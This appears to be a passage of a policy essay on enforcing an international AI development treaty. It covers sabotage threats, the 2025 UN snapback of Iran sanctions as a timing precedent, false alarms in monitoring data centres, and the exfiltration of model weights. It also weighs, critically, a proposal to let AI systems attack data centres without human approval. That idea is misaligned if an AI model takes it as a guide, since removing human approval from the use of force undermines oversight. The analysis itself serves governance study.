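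Forethought worries most that the other side would decide not to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works when fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking, but this agreement works only if the victim of cheating does attack, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. The victim might also end up relatively weaker. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. Both also keep older chips in storage, of which the United States has 80 per cent and China 8 per cent. If China punished an American violation, its compute would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth.

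China might do it anyway if it believed the American project could end in a global catastrophe. Plan A depends on both governments continuing to believe this for more than a decade, through changes of leadership and while AI makes their citizens rich.

Sabotage also requires a clear line between permitted and forbidden projects. An army crosses a border on a particular day, but a company can turn a permitted model into a forbidden one in many small steps. A rival that waits until it is certain of a violation may act too late, while one that acts on suspicion may attack a project that was obeying the rules.

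### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed UN sanctions to return without a new vote to impose them. The Security Council lifted its sanctions under Resolution 2231, but any country still in the agreement could bring them back by reporting a serious breach. They would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could ensure their return by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. In the League's Council in 1931, by contrast, a single vote had been enough to block action.

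| Date | Event | Days from notification |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | Britain, France and Germany report Iran's breach | 0 |
| 19 September | Council rejects a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted | 22 |
| 26 September | Council rejects a Russian and Chinese proposal for more time | 29 |
| 27 September, evening in New York | UN sanctions return | 30 |
| 29 September | European Union restores its own sanctions | 32 |

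The legal procedure kept exactly to its timetable. But Iran had first exceeded the agreement's limits on enriched uranium in July 2019, after the United States left the agreement and restored its own sanctions. The European governments spent the next six years trying to save the deal by negotiation. They used the procedure more than two months after Israeli and American bombers had attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and only because their right to use it was about to expire on 18 October 2025.

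The economic effect was slower and harder to measure. Iran's currency fell to record lows around the deadline, but American sanctions had already restricted its oil sales and banking for seven years. Russia and China called the restoration invalid, and China was the main buyer of Iranian oil. Two months later, Iran still had not let international inspectors check its stock of highly enriched uranium, which they had last verified before the bombing in June.

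The thirty-day rule shortened only one part of the enforcement delay. It did not shorten the years before anyone used it, or the time the sanctions needed to change Iran's policy. The same would be true of AI. If the coalition in the earlier illustration replaced the League's 46 days with an automatic thirty, it would save only 16 days out of about five months. If the thirty days ended in an immediate shutdown of the chips, the coalition would have 4.7 months left for detection in the 5.7-month case and 3.4 months in the 4.4-month case.

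### Faster procedures and what they cost

Governments can also settle the triggers beforehand. A fixed limit on training compute is easier to apply quickly than a ban on "dangerous" AI, because inspectors can count operations but may argue for months about what is dangerous. In an emergency, the draft treaty's chief official could tighten the limits at once. Unless the United States or China vetoed them, the new limits would last thirty days, then lapse unless the council approved them. This would give the council time to think while the restriction was in force, as Briand's telegram did in the Greek–Bulgarian conflict of 1925.

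Stationing inspectors at a site in advance saves the time it takes to appoint them and send them there. They also know what normal activity looks like, so they may notice a change sooner. The League had no such inspectors in Manchuria.

A faster procedure leaves less time to discover mistakes. Suppose inspectors monitor 500 data centres, and their equipment wrongly reports a violation at each one once in fifty years. That makes ten false alarms a year. If a real breakout happens once a decade, there are a hundred false alarms for every true one, even if the equipment detects every breakout. It would be expensive but tolerable to switch off a data centre for two days after each alarm, but it would not be tolerable to bomb it.

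Forethought raises the possibility of letting AI systems attack data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would prevent a president's hesitation from delaying the attack and make the threat more credible, but a software fault or forged signal could then start a war. Enforcers could avoid most of this risk by starting with a quick shutdown that people can reverse, then taking longer to decide whether to use force, although this works only for chips they can switch off.

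Speed can also make a crisis worse, because a government that expects an attack within hours of discovery has reason to protect its data centres with troops or prepare to attack its rival's data centres first. The draft treaty asks members not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression, but the government that was attacked may not agree that the attack was justified.

Governments may also refuse such rules, because the features that make enforcement fast take away their freedom to decide later. Under Plan A, the American government would have to keep the country's most valuable computers abroad and let China stop them. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms likely to win over Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a large American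 lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back.

Even governments that sign may leave. The draft treaty requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A country that intended to break out could give notice but keep its chips, and its rivals would again have to rely on force or sanctions. Astral Codex Ten notes that the United States left the Iran agreement about two years after it took effect, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026.

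Governments would have more reason to stay in the agreement if they gained more from it. Gan considers a version in which both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In the model, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. When Gan applies a cut of that size to the agreement's payoffs, cooperation holds until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. A violator would catch up just as quickly, but both governments would be willing to pay for closer monitoring.

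### Where the 1930s are a poor guide

Italy could not hide its invasion, so the League lost almost no time on detection. A large data centre is just as visible, but an outside observer cannot tell whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Enforcers may therefore know about every building and still miss the breakout. If the violator uses small or disguised sites, enforcers may not know about the buildings either. Detection could then take most of the response window.

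Ethiopia and China eventually regained the land they lost in the 1930s. Haile Selassie returned to Addis Ababa in May 1941, after British and Ethiopian forces had defeated the Italians, and China recovered Manchuria after Japan's defeat in 1945. Recovery took years and a world war, but it was possible because armies can retake land.

An AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. Destroying the data centre that trained it would not destroy a copy in another country, and researchers would still know any new methods they had learned. The violator would need chips to run the copy, so an attack could slow its work a great deal. But other governments could never be certain they had found every copy, just as the inspectors in Iran could not account for the uranium after the bombing.

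A slow connection can make it harder to copy a model out of a data centre. A one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours to transfer at a billion bits per second, but about 25 years at ten thousand bits per second. Plan A proposes limits of roughly this kind, along with searches of people who enter or leave. A data centre that serves millions of customers would need a much faster connection, so inspectors would have to check what passed through it.

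If the weights get out, the enforcers may have lost their best chance to stop the project, even if it is still well short of a decisive capability. By contrast, the League could have saved Ethiopia at any time before the Italians reached Addis Ababa. In an AI breakout, the enforcers might have to shut the project down before the violator finishes copying its model, which could be months before the response window ends.
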